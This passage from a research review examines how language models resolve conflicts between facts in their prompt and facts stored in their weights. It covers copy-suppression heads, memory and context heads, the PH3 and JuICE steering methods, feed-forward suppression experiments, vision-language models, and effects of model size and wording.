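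At the final position, the logit lens showed both answers rising from layer to layer, with Google pulling ahead after the fifth layer. Attention layers contributed more to this lead than feed-forward layers. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated the measurement in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) and found that attention layers added up to about 1.3 to the logit difference, compared with about 0.7 for feed-forward layers. These are only direct effects, so they do not show that feed-forward layers matter less for the memorised answer.

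Two heads in GPT-2 small pushed the answer strongly towards Apple: L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10. Together they supplied about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution against the prompt answer. They attended mainly to "Google", as the heads that copy it do, rather than attending to "iPhone" and retrieving its maker. They did not raise the logit of Apple (their effect on it was below the average for heads in their layers), but they lowered the logit of Google more than any other head in the network. If Google would otherwise score 15 and Apple 14, a head that subtracts 2 from Google puts Apple first without adding any information about the iPhone.

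Removing both heads reduced the share of memorised answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the heads by multiplying each one's attention weight from the final position to "Google" by 5, which raised the share from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%. The researchers had tried four factors and chosen the one that worked best, but the choice of heads clearly mattered. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied moderate factors to random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small, and the model mostly kept giving the prompt answer.

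### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

Two explanations fit these results. The heads might suppress an answer because it conflicts with what the model has stored, or they might suppress any token the model is about to copy. Earlier work supports the second explanation, called copy suppression. Campregher and colleagues report that McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on several kinds of text in 2023 and found that it generally works against copying. Such a head could be useful even where no facts are involved, because it would reduce errors such as wrongly predicting "Dursley" after "Mrs".

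Campregher and colleagues tested the two explanations by putting the true answer in the prompt, so that it first stated that Apple developed the iPhone and then asked for the same sentence again. Strengthening the heads made right answers steadily less common, though it should have made little difference if the heads responded only to false statements. With the attention weights multiplied by 10, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B each gave the right answer less than 70% of the time. Pythia's wrong answers were mostly words such as "the" and "also".

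This is good evidence for general copy suppression. The loss was smaller than the effect on false statements, but we would expect that under either explanation. When the prompt is true, the stored association also supports Apple, so Apple can lose some of its score and still come first.

Copy suppression may also explain the results for head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b. If that head normally suppresses copying, reversing it would make it promote copying. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that the number of answers beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440 when they reversed the head. In 92% of these later answers, the prompt answer came next, so the model was repeating the prompt's first sentence almost word for word. Strengthening a copy-suppressing head would also produce few extra memorised answers, as Yu and colleagues found. The geographical words in the head's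 weights are consistent with copy suppression too, because Campregher and colleagues found words for places and languages in L20H18, one of the three heads that lower the prompt answer in Pythia-6.9B. But they did not test Pythia-1.4b, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

### Where the right answer comes from

If the heads only lower the score of Google, something else must supply Apple. One source may be the prompt itself, since CounterFact often asks who makes products such as "Microsoft Office 2007" or the "Honda Aviator". Campregher and colleagues found that the subject contained the right answer in 62.3% of the prompts for GPT-2 small. Strengthening the two heads by a factor of 10 produced the memorised answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others, where the model gave neither answer in 45% of cases.

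Much of what looked like factual recall in GPT-2 small was therefore probably copying from another part of the prompt. Pythia-6.9B relied less on this copying. Only 2,855 of its 10,000 prompts contained the answer, and on the rest, strengthening its heads raised the share of memorised answers from about 30% to about 40%.

Dotsinski and colleagues also found that the data included facts the models did not know, which Ortu and colleagues had meant to exclude. When the false statement was absent, GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so for 9,137. The main results held with corrected sets of prompts. In GPT-2 small, strengthening the same two heads raised the share of memorised answers from 5% to 46%, counting only cases in which the model gave either the memorised answer or the false one from the prompt.

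Changing the wording of the prompt had effects of a similar size. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small gave the memorised answer in just under half of cases with its heads unchanged. When they also strengthened the heads, the model gave the prompt's answer for only 175 of 4,329 prompts, but it gave neither answer for more than 1,300. Campregher and colleagues changed only the first sentence, to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google.", which raised the share of memorised answers from 4% to 22%.

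The original 96% figure therefore depends heavily on the prompt containing the same sentence twice, which is an ideal case for induction heads. It is weak evidence of how often GPT-2 small would accept a false statement in ordinary text. The strength of copying and suppression in these experiments may be unusual for the same reason.

### Memory heads and context heads

The two heads in GPT-2 small oppose the prompt's answer. Other heads could still retrieve the memorised answer, as they do when there is no conflict. Jin, Cao and colleagues looked for these retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using capitals the models knew and prompts like the Polish one (*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, 2024).

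The first experiment blocked attention from the final position to particular words. When GPT-2 XL gave the memorised answer, blocking its attention to the false capital in the middle and later layers made the memorised answer more likely. Blocking its attention to the country in the false statement made the memorised answer less likely. So the country's name seems to be a source of the memorised answer in this model, which fits the account of recall through enrichment and extraction. When the prompt stated the true capital and then a false one, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time. In that case it seemed to copy the answer from the text and no longer depended on the country's name.

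Jin and colleagues then estimated each head's importance to each answer and selected the top 5% for each. Using the logit lens, they found that the "memory heads" mostly extracted the memorised answer, while the "context heads" mostly extracted the answer given in the prompt. They suggested that the two groups might be mutually exclusive.

They built a method for controlling the model, called PH3, on this distinction. To score a head's importance for the prompt answer, it uses a form of activation patching:

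1. Run the model on the normal prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a prompt in which a meaningless token replaces the false capital, and save the outputs again.
3. Run the normal prompt once more with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

The score is the resulting change in the probability of the prompt answer relative to the memorised one. The other heads are held fixed so that they don't respond to the change, and the score therefore measures the effect of one head alone. A similar procedure that replaces the country's name gives the scores for the memorised answer. PH3 then removes the heads that most reduce the relative probability of the answer the user wants.

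By removing attention heads, PH3 could raise either the average share of memorised capitals from 49.7% to 93.7% or that of prompt answers from 50.3% to 88.8%, across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. It usually worked well when it removed about 5% of heads, or 60 heads in GPT-2 XL. Yu and colleagues had earlier got only a small increase in memorised answers, but they changed one head at a time.

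Jin and colleagues consider these heads universal because heads chosen using facts about capitals also worked for other relations. The evidence is uneven. In GPT-2 XL, removing them raised memorised answers about official languages from 42.2% to 74.4%, but those about continents only from 41.5% to 53.1%. In Llama 2 13B, memorised answers about continents rose only from 5.6% to 11.9%. In a more realistic task, GPT-2 XL answered questions using five retrieved passages, and removing a few per cent of its heads raised the share of right answers it recovered from 45.6% to 52.2%.

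### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether a head keeps its role when the prompt changes. They compared three kinds of prompt in Gemma 2B. The first contained only the question. The second added a single false sentence before the question, and the third instead added a paragraph that treated the falsehood as established, for example by describing Beijing as the cultural and political heart of France.

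Removing almost any attention or feed-forward layer made the right capital less likely when the prompt contained only the question, and more likely when it contained the false paragraph. With a single false sentence, the effect depended on the layer. Removing a layer therefore seems to lower the probability of whichever answer the model would otherwise give, and a researcher who tests only one kind of prompt can easily mistake this general effect for a specialised role.

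The same thing happened with individual heads. Li and colleagues list the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt answer after a single false sentence:

| Head in Gemma 2B | Change in prompt answer, false sentence | Change in prompt answer, false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

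Removing head 9.3 or 13.5 helped the prompt answer in one case and harmed it in the other. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the prompt answer would be a memory head in Jin and colleagues' sense. Two of them change roles under either name.)

Changes to several heads also interfered with each other. After the false paragraph, the right capital had a probability of 0.03. The most helpful single removal raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three heads raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14, although removing each of them alone had helped.

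A small theoretical model shows how one head could support both answers. It has two attention layers with one head each, and no feed-forward layers. The first is a previous-token head and the second an induction head, which can also attend to a subject and output the stored answer. Let C1 be the strength with which the second head attends to the token it could copy, C2 the strength with which it attends to the subject, C3 the strength with which it copies, and C4 the strength of the stored association. Because attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, the prompt answer comes first if

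exp(C1) · C3 > exp(C2) · C4

With C1 = 2, C3 = 1, C2 = 1 and C4 = 2, the left side is about 7.4 and the right side about 5.4, so the model gives the answer in the prompt. If more training on the fact raises C4 to 3, the right side rises to about 8.2 and the model gives the memorised answer. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that common facts are harder to override.

Suppose a researcher removes the first head to promote the memorised answer. The second head can no longer find the token to copy, so it attends to the subject and outputs the fact. Both heads would have counted as context heads in the intact model, but removing both would also remove the fact. Li and colleagues proved that training a simplified version of this model can produce a head that does both jobs. But without feed-forward layers, the model has to store its facts in attention, so the proof doesn't establish whether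 heads 9.3 and 13.5 change roles because they do both jobs.

### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to avoid both problems. To deal with heads whose roles change, it tests each head on a few prompts of all three kinds and discards any that helps on some kinds and hurts on others. It then picks the best five or ten heads to strengthen and the same number to weaken.

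To deal with interference, it runs the model twice on each prompt. The first run is normal, and JuICE saves the outputs of the selected heads. In the second run, it adds a multiple of the saved output to what each of these heads now produces:

new output = output in second run + β · output in first run

The factor β is positive for heads to be strengthened and negative for heads to be weakened. In a single run, weakening an early head changes the input to later heads, so the method might weaken a head that has just switched to supporting the right answer. The saved outputs come from the unmodified model, where the heads still have the roles they were selected for.

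The table shows how often six models gave the true answer after a paragraph that argued for a false answer, averaged over six kinds of facts. "One run" is the same method without the saved outputs.

| Model | Unchanged | PH3 | One run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.2% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.4% | 39.2% | 73.7% | 84.7% |
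| OLMo 7B | 1.8% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.0% | 43.2% | 51.6% | 63.5% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 50.2% |

JuICE needed only four examples to choose its heads, while PH3 used 200 (both needed further examples to set their strength). All the heads were chosen using prompts about capitals, but they also worked for athletes, authors and companies. Accuracy on questions without a false statement stayed about the same or improved on average. The second run added 3 to 21 percentage points, so interference between heads matters much more in some models than in others.

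JuICE can also make a model favour the prompt over its stored facts. One test asks the model to give a proverb an unusual ending, such as completing "Better late than" with "early". Across five tests of whether the model follows the prompt, average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.2% in Gemma and from 43.4% to 66.8% in Llama 3, but only from 48.3% to 52.2% in Phi-2. JuICE also takes more time and memory because it runs the model twice, and Li and colleagues present it mainly as a test of their account of the mechanism.

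### Weaker specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B

Dotsinski and colleagues also applied Ortu and colleagues' method to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model only slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B. Under the logit lens, neither answer's logit rose much before about layer 20 of 32, and about half of each final logit appeared in the last layer. Only one head, L27H20, clearly favoured the prompt answer, while many heads each contributed a little to the memorised one. Switching off L27H20, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the memorised answer, raised the share of memorised answers only from 15% to 22%. Similar changes had raised it to about 50% in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

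The researchers suggest that control over the answer may be spread over more heads in Llama, or that the logit lens may fail to identify the heads that matter. In Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, JuICE raised accuracy from 0.4% to 84.7% by changing at most 20 of 1,024 heads. JuICE selects heads by how changing them affects the answer, so it also finds heads that work indirectly through later layers, which direct effects miss. The comparison is not decisive because the two experiments used different prompts and slightly different models. But it suggests that a small share of heads can still control the answer in Llama 3, even if no two or three of them dominate and their direct effects do not reveal them.

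### What survives of dedicated heads

There is good evidence that particular heads have a large and repeatable influence. Dotsinski et al. and Campregher et al. both confirmed the importance of L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small and of three heads in Pythia-6.9B, using other wordings and, in one case, better data. The studies are not fully independent, since both come from the University of Amsterdam and share an author. In Gemma and the Llama models, the effects come from larger sets of heads, though still a small share of the total.

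The labels "memory head" and "context head" are less reliable, because they describe a head's effect on one kind of prompt. L10H7 would count as a memory head in any experiment with false statements, but it also suppresses true answers that appear in the prompt. Strengthening it to protect a model from misinformation would also make the model worse at repeating correct information from documents.

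A head's effect can also depend on the type of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that head L24H5 supports the prompt answer when the answer is a place and the memorised answer when it is a language. Its effect averages 0.03 over all prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search for heads with a large average effect would miss it even though its effect on individual prompts is often large. In GPT-2 small, the strongest heads varied in strength between answer types but always favoured the same side. Campregher and colleagues suspect that larger models have more specialised heads, but two models from different families are not enough to establish this.

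Strict exclusivity therefore fails in at least Gemma 2B and Pythia-6.9B. But JuICE works only because some heads have the same effect in all three kinds of prompt. Those heads were selected using facts about capitals and also helped with facts about athletes and companies, so they are the best candidates for dedicated heads. Li and colleagues did not examine what these heads do. Some may retrieve the stored fact from the subject, as Jin and colleagues' memory heads seem to, while others may only suppress copying. Campregher and colleagues' test with true statements could distinguish the two, because strengthening a head should make a true answer more likely if the head retrieves facts and less likely if it suppresses copying.

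## Does the prompt outvote the feed-forward memory or stop it from being read?

When a model answers "London" to the Polish prompt, the context may have outweighed its stored association with Warsaw at the final position, where contributions to the two answers add up. Alternatively, the feed-forward layers at the word "Poland" may never have retrieved the association. The answer alone does not distinguish these cases, and the studies of attention heads mostly measured what arrives at the final position.

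Under the outvoting hypothesis, the feed-forward layers at "Poland" retrieve Warsaw as they would without the false statement, and attention heads carry it to the final position. Suppose this gives Warsaw a logit of 6, while other heads copy London from the first sentence and give it a logit of 9. The model then predicts London.

Under the suppression hypothesis, attention adds information from the earlier sentence to the vector at "Poland" before the feed-forward layers there retrieve the fact. The changed vector no longer matches the keys that would add Warsaw. Warsaw's logit is then only 1, so a logit of 3 is enough for London to rank higher.

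The two hypotheses predict the same answer but different results when researchers intervene. The table gives the Warsaw logit minus the London logit for these invented numbers.

| Intervention | Outvoting | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 − 9 = −3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Remove the feed-forward outputs at "Poland" | 0 − 9 = −9 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Stop "Poland" from attending to the false statement | 6 − 9 = −3 | 6 − 3 = +3 |
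| Do the same, but restore the original feed-forward outputs at "Poland" | 6 − 9 = −3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

The last row combines blocked attention with activation patching, which restores the feed-forward outputs from the unmodified run. If blocking attention makes Warsaw a more likely answer only because the feed-forward layers start retrieving it again, patching should cancel the increase. If attention had instead been writing London directly into the vector at "Poland", the increase should remain.

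Because a position cannot attend to later ones, the false statement can suppress retrieval only at a mention of the subject that follows it. In the Polish prompt, the feed-forward layers therefore still retrieve Warsaw at the first "Poland", and retrieval can be suppressed only at the second. The final position can attend to both mentions, so Warsaw can still reach the answer through the first even if suppression at the second is complete. This may be why, in Jin and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 XL gave the memorised answer less readily when it could not attend to the country in the false statement. If a user asks the question first and pastes in a document afterwards, the document cannot affect what the feed-forward layers retrieve at the subject in the question.

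### Named and pictured subjects

The most direct test of suppression uses vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave such models a false written statement about a subject, then asked a question that either named the subject or showed it in a picture. For example, a prompt could state that the Eiffel Tower is in Japan and then ask where the building is, identifying it by name or with a photograph.

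They collected 37,970 conflicts of this kind about celebrities, buildings and artworks. For each model, they kept only those where the model could identify the picture and recall the true fact from both the name and the picture. This left from 1,088 conflicts for Ministral-3-8B to 2,600 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The table shows how often the models gave the memorised answer for named subjects and for pictured ones.

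| Model | Celebrity's occupation | Building's country | Artwork's artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% → 25% | 2% → 83% | 6% → 37% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12% → 13% | 4% → 3% | 13% → 7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49% → 77% | 89% → 99% | 26% → 75% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 60% → 75% | 91% → 98% | 37% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26% → 61% | 22% → 35% | 4% → 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43% → 60% | 81% → 83% | 24% → 64% |
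| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14% → 22% | 35% → 56% | 15% → 24% |

In every model except Gemma-3-27B, pictures made memorised answers more common for all three facts. There was almost no difference for birth years, because the models rarely gave the memorised year with either version of the prompt. The false statement and the stored fact are the same in both versions, so the difference must come from how the model processes the subject.

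### Blocking attention to the false statement

Paraselli and colleagues looked for the cause in the smallest model of each family, using the three facts in the table. They first removed the feed-forward outputs at the subject's tokens, five consecutive layers at a time, and measured the model's preference as

M = log P(memorised answer) − log P(prompt answer)

Removing feed-forward layers lowered M considerably for pictured subjects, bringing it closer to its value for named subjects. The early layers had the largest effect in Qwen and Gemma, as did layers 9 to 14 in Ministral. Removing the layers made much less difference for named subjects. The results for pictured subjects therefore match what the outvoting hypothesis predicts, since the feed-forward layers still support the memorised answer in those cases.

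The weak effect for named subjects fits suppression, but feed-forward layers might also retrieve less for a name than for a picture even without a conflict. To test this, the researchers stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement, from the first layer up to a chosen one. The final position could still attend to the statement and copy from it. For named subjects, this moved M strongly towards the memorised answer, and also restoring the original feed-forward outputs at the subject removed most of the shift. For pictured subjects, blocking attention changed M only slightly, and restoring the outputs made little further difference.

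This is good evidence of suppression at named subjects in three models. But M is a difference between two answers, so it does not show whether the feed-forward layers had stopped supporting the memorised answer or had started supporting the prompt answer. In Gemma, removing only one or three layers at pictured subjects slightly favoured the memorised answer, which hints at the second effect. If this were the main effect for named subjects, removing their feed-forward outputs should have clearly favoured the memorised answer, but it did not.

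Suppression is also incomplete. Ministral-3-8B gave the true country for 89% of named buildings, despite the false statement. A prompt can also override the memory without suppressing it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the memorised artist for only 52% of pictured artworks, although the feed-forward layers still supported that answer. When the model gave the false artist, the prompt had probably outvoted the memory. The same model therefore seems to use both mechanisms.

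In the blocking experiment, M unexpectedly peaked in many cases when the researchers blocked attention up to the middle layers, and fell slightly when they blocked later layers too. Late attention to the false statement may therefore sometimes help the memorised answer. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the model also gathers stored facts at the subject's name inside the statement, as it would at the first "Poland" in the Polish prompt.

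### Why pictures escape suppression

Paraselli and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. A model can identify a named subject within a few layers, but it needs more layers to turn image patches into a representation that resembles the name. By then, it is too late for attention to connect the picture with the false statement and suppress retrieval.

To test this, they ran the model without the false statement, saved the vectors at the image tokens from a late layer, and inserted them into the first layer of a run that included the statement. The second run therefore started with image vectors the model had already processed. The rate of memorised answers fell towards the rate for named subjects. In Ministral, this worked only with vectors from late layers, and with vectors from about layer 30 onwards, more of the answers matched neither the memorised association nor the statement.

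In another test, the researchers changed the false statement to refer to a picture, as in "The person pictured is a novelist". Questions that named the person then produced more memorised answers, while questions that repeated the picture produced fewer. A different photograph of the same person had a weaker effect. Suppression therefore seems to depend on how similarly the statement and the question represent the subject, not on whether the subject appears as text.

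However, the timing account leaves it unclear how the early feed-forward layers could retrieve facts about a picture's subject if the model identifies the picture only in later layers. Removing the early layers may instead have stopped the model from recognising the picture, which would also make memorised answers less likely. Alternatively, the early layers may recognise the subject in an image-specific form that can be used to retrieve facts but that attention cannot match to a written name.

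In Gemma-3-27B, blocking attention favoured the memorised answer for both named and pictured subjects, so this model seems to suppress retrieval in both cases. Its size does not explain this, because the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B still had a gap. The account may also not apply to every kind of fact. When Paraselli and colleagues repeated the ablation with birth years, removing feed-forward layers did not favour the prompt answer for either kind of subject. They suggest models may store birth years differently.

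Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the gap. It remained at 27 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 31 in Ministral-3-8B. In Gemma-3-12B it fell from 27 to 16 points, but mainly because the model gave more memorised answers about named subjects.

### Does suppression need a contradiction?

Paraselli and colleagues describe attention as detecting a conflict, but their blocking experiment would give the same result if any earlier text about a subject reduced retrieval. Experiments with true documents can help distinguish these possibilities.

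In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 short documents that contained the right answer, such as the fact that the poet Eavan Boland was born in Dublin. In causal tracing on Llama 2, restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token recovered an average of about 20 percentage points of the answer's probability without a document, but less than 4 with one, across 50 facts. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by largely the same group on about 1,200 facts, found that providing a document reduced this recovery about tenfold in Llama 2 and 35-fold in Phi-2.

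This suggests that a document can reduce the role of feed-forward memory even when it agrees with that memory. But the prompt also included an instruction to use the document "and not prior knowledge", which may have had a separate effect. When there was a document, the tracing also added noise to the whole document as well as the subject, and the document noise could have disturbed the later processing of the restored outputs.

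Wadhwa and colleagues also stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the question. Without a document, the answer's probability fell by about 95% in Llama 2 and nearly 60% in Phi-2. With a document, it fell by less than 5% in both. They conclude that the models hardly use their stored knowledge when a document is present, but outvoting could produce the same result. Suppose Dublin gets a logit of 6 from memory and 9 from the document, while its only serious rival gets 3. Without the 6 from memory, Dublin still leads 9 to 3, and its probability stays above 99%.

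The final position also took in less from the subject when the prompt included a document. One measure of the size of this contribution fell from 9.0 to 5.6 in Llama 2 and from 72.6 to 10.7 in Phi-2. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so attention to the document leaves less for the subject. This suggests that a stored fact can also be lost even if the feed-forward layers retrieve it in full, because the heads at the final position may then read less of it.

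Even irrelevant text may reduce recall. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models stopped giving a correct stored answer in more than 60% of cases when the prompt contained additional text, relevant or not. The paper attributes this partly to feed-forward layers overwriting the prompt with stored knowledge, but such overwriting would make stored answers more common. Less retrieval at the subject, or less attention to it, would explain the result better. Some of what looks like a response to a contradiction may therefore be a general effect of adding text.

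### Feed-forward activity when a model ignores the prompt

If suppression decides between the two answers, feed-forward layers at the subject should be more active when the model gives the memorised answer. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) examined this in *A Glitch in the Matrix?* using Fakepedia, a set of 6,090 invented encyclopedia paragraphs, one of which describes Apple's operating system iOS 8 as a Nintendo product. GPT-2 XL gave grounded answers, meaning answers that followed the paragraph, in 36.8% of cases, and Llama 2 7B did so in 58.9%.

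A variant of causal tracing replaces the subject with meaningless tokens and then restores the outputs at one token in all layers at once. When the answer was ungrounded, restoring the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token had a large effect. When it was grounded, no single component stood out. A classifier using 18 such measurements labelled GPT-2 XL's answers as grounded or ungrounded with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The feed-forward effect at the subject's last token was its most useful feature.

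The results fit suppression, but outvoting would produce a similar pattern because the method measures how far a component restores the answer the model originally gave. If that answer was Nintendo, feed-forward layers that retrieve Apple would not restore it, however active they were. To tell the two hypotheses apart, researchers would have to measure the effect on the memorised answer in both cases.

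### Stored knowledge added in late layers

Models also make errors in which stored knowledge seems to enter late and override a document. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B Chat on tasks such as question answering and summarising. The documents were accurate, but the model sometimes contradicted them or added unsupported claims.

They applied the logit lens immediately before and after each feed-forward layer to measure how much the layer changed the predicted probabilities. In the late layers, this change was larger on average in responses with such errors. To test whether the layers could cause errors, they took accurate responses and multiplied the outputs of five late feed-forward layers by ten. This lowered the probability of the accurate responses much more than doing the same to neighbouring layers did.

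Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers add too much stored knowledge. However, their score only measures how much a layer changes the prediction, and that change need not involve a stored fact. Late feed-forward layers also make simpler changes, such as turning "brown" into "Brown" in BLOOM. Multiplying an output by ten also takes the model far outside its normal range.

In 77.5% of the cases with errors, attention pointed to the right part of the document, as judged by GPT-4o, so the model seems to have lost the information afterwards. Sun and colleagues suggest that heads which suppress copying may be responsible.

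Later studies have had mixed results. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that more feed-forward units were active in the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct when its answers contradicted a document than when they didn't. Weakening these layers made contradictions less likely. But the study classified the answers by asking the model each question without the document and checking whether its usual answer agreed with the document. The two groups of answers therefore also differed in whether the model's memory was right, which could explain some of the difference in activity.

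In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern for citations. They had Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B write reports from up to 15 documents and compared correct source numbers with false ones. The feed-forward layers they selected made larger changes to the residual stream when the citation was correct. They suggest that stored knowledge helps to confirm what the documents contain. This is also a guess, because the content of a change can't be determined from its size. The results do show that strong feed-forward activity does not by itself mean a model is ignoring its documents.

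### Early suppression and late additions in one model

Early suppression and late additions are compatible because they occur at different positions and layers. Suppression affects retrieval at the subject, mostly in early and middle layers. The late additions Sun and colleagues measured occur at the position where the model produces its answer.

In the invented example, suppression leaves Warsaw with a logit of 1 and London with 3. Late feed-forward layers at the final position may still read the country's name from the residual stream and convert it into a capital, as Merullo and colleagues observed in GPT-2 medium. If these layers add 3 to Warsaw's logit, it rises to 4 and exceeds London's. A model can therefore suppress a fact at the subject and still give the memorised answer.

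The order of the prompt also matters. In the prompts that Sun and colleagues describe, the question comes before the documents, so the documents cannot suppress anything at the subject's position in the question. Long responses create more opportunities for late additions, because each new token becomes the final position for the next prediction.

It is still uncertain whether both effects occur in the same model. Paraselli and colleagues intervened at the subject in vision-language models, while Sun and colleagues changed late layers in a text-only model. Blocking attention at the subject and measuring the late feed-forward outputs in the same model would show whether late additions make up for facts suppressed earlier.

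### Why small direct contributions can be misleading

Feed-forward memory seems to play only a minor role in some measurements at the final position, such as those by Dotsinski and colleagues in GPT-2 small, but these measurements cover only direct effects.

Suppose a feed-forward layer adds the vector m at "Poland", and a later head carries part of it to the final position. With normalisation left out, this raises the logit of Warsaw by

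w · (m W · u(Warsaw))

where w is the head's attention weight on "Poland", W is the head's matrix and u(Warsaw) is the output column for Warsaw. If w is 0.5 and the part in brackets is 8, Warsaw gains 4. A measurement of direct effects credits all 4 to the attention head and none to the feed-forward layer, although removing that layer's output would eliminate the gain.

A large contribution from attention does not mean that the answer came from the prompt. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained GPT-2 XL on biographies of invented people, some with two versions that conflicted on a detail such as the person's university. The test prompts asked for the conflicting detail without stating either version, so both possible answers had to come from the weights. Under the logit lens, attention layers still contributed more than feed-forward layers. The conflict became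 visible only from layer 40 of 48, where the model grew less certain while the same model trained without the contradictions grew more certain.

If the prompt suppresses retrieval, even removing the feed-forward outputs at the subject can make memory look unimportant. In the invented example, this removal lowers Warsaw's logit only from 1 to 0, because attention has already prevented most of the retrieval. Without the false statement, the same removal would lower the logit by 6.

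## What makes a model follow its prompt or its memory, and can the choice be steered?

Yu and colleagues found that the memorised answer was more likely with larger models and more common countries, but they tested only GPT-2 and Pythia models, with one kind of fact and one wording. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, and added five kinds of fact: athletes' sports, book authors, company founders, company headquarters and official languages.

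### Size and missing knowledge

Larger models tended to give a higher share of memorised answers. The rank correlation between size and that share was 0.53 across all models and facts, where 1 would mean that a larger model always gives more. The correlation varied between model families. It averaged 0.85 in the Qwen3 models without further training, but was −0.56 in Pythia for facts about company headquarters.

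Part of the effect is probably that larger models have stored more of the facts. Without a false statement in the prompt, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of them and the largest 53%. The correlations for separate kinds of fact also support this. They were only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which all but the smallest models recalled well, and between 0.77 and 0.81 for the other four kinds.

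*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in three Llama 3 models. The 1-billion-parameter model repeated a false capital from the prompt in 48% of cases, the 3-billion model in 8% and the 8-billion model in 0.5%. For Olympic gold medallists, which the models know less well, the figures were 100%, 95% and 77%. In programming tasks, by contrast, the two larger models followed the prompt more often than the smallest did. When told that Python had dropped a function, they were more likely to avoid it, though all three models usually kept using it. Avoiding a function means finding another way to write the program, which is harder than repeating the name of a city. Larger models may therefore store facts more strongly and also be better at acting on their prompts.

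### Common facts and further training

Because most developers do not publish their training data, Fouilhé and colleagues used a general word-frequency list to estimate how often each country is mentioned. In 17 of the 31 models, memorised answers were clearly more common for frequently mentioned countries. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, frequency made no difference.

Qwen3-14B is a weak counterexample because it gave the memorised capital in at most 2.4% of cases in any frequency group, which left little room for frequency to have an effect. The base version, which had no further training after pretraining, is more informative. It gave the memorised capital in 21–32% of cases in every group, with no upward trend. Qwen3's developers report training on 36 trillion tokens, so even rare countries may have appeared often enough for the model to store their capitals firmly. The word list may also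 be a poor guide to Qwen3's training data.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of memorised answers by an average of 13 percentage points in Qwen3 and 5 in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 21 in the Instruct versions. For book authors, the share fell by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 62 in Ministral-3-8B Instruct. All models received plain text without the usual chat format and had only ten tokens to answer, so the same models may behave differently as assistants.

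### Wording and surrounding text

The wording of the question had the largest effect on whether a model followed its prompt or its memory. After the false statement, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital in 0% of cases when the prompt asked "What is the capital of Poland?", and in 95% when it continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In GPT-2 models, wording changed the share of memorised answers by only 7 to 16 points. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 80 points, but that figure seems to come from a test on Pythia models alone.

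Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the short false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. This raised the share of prompt answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points and a maximum of 57. Length alone does not explain the increase. An unrelated paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised the share from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8b but lowered it by 39 points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model.

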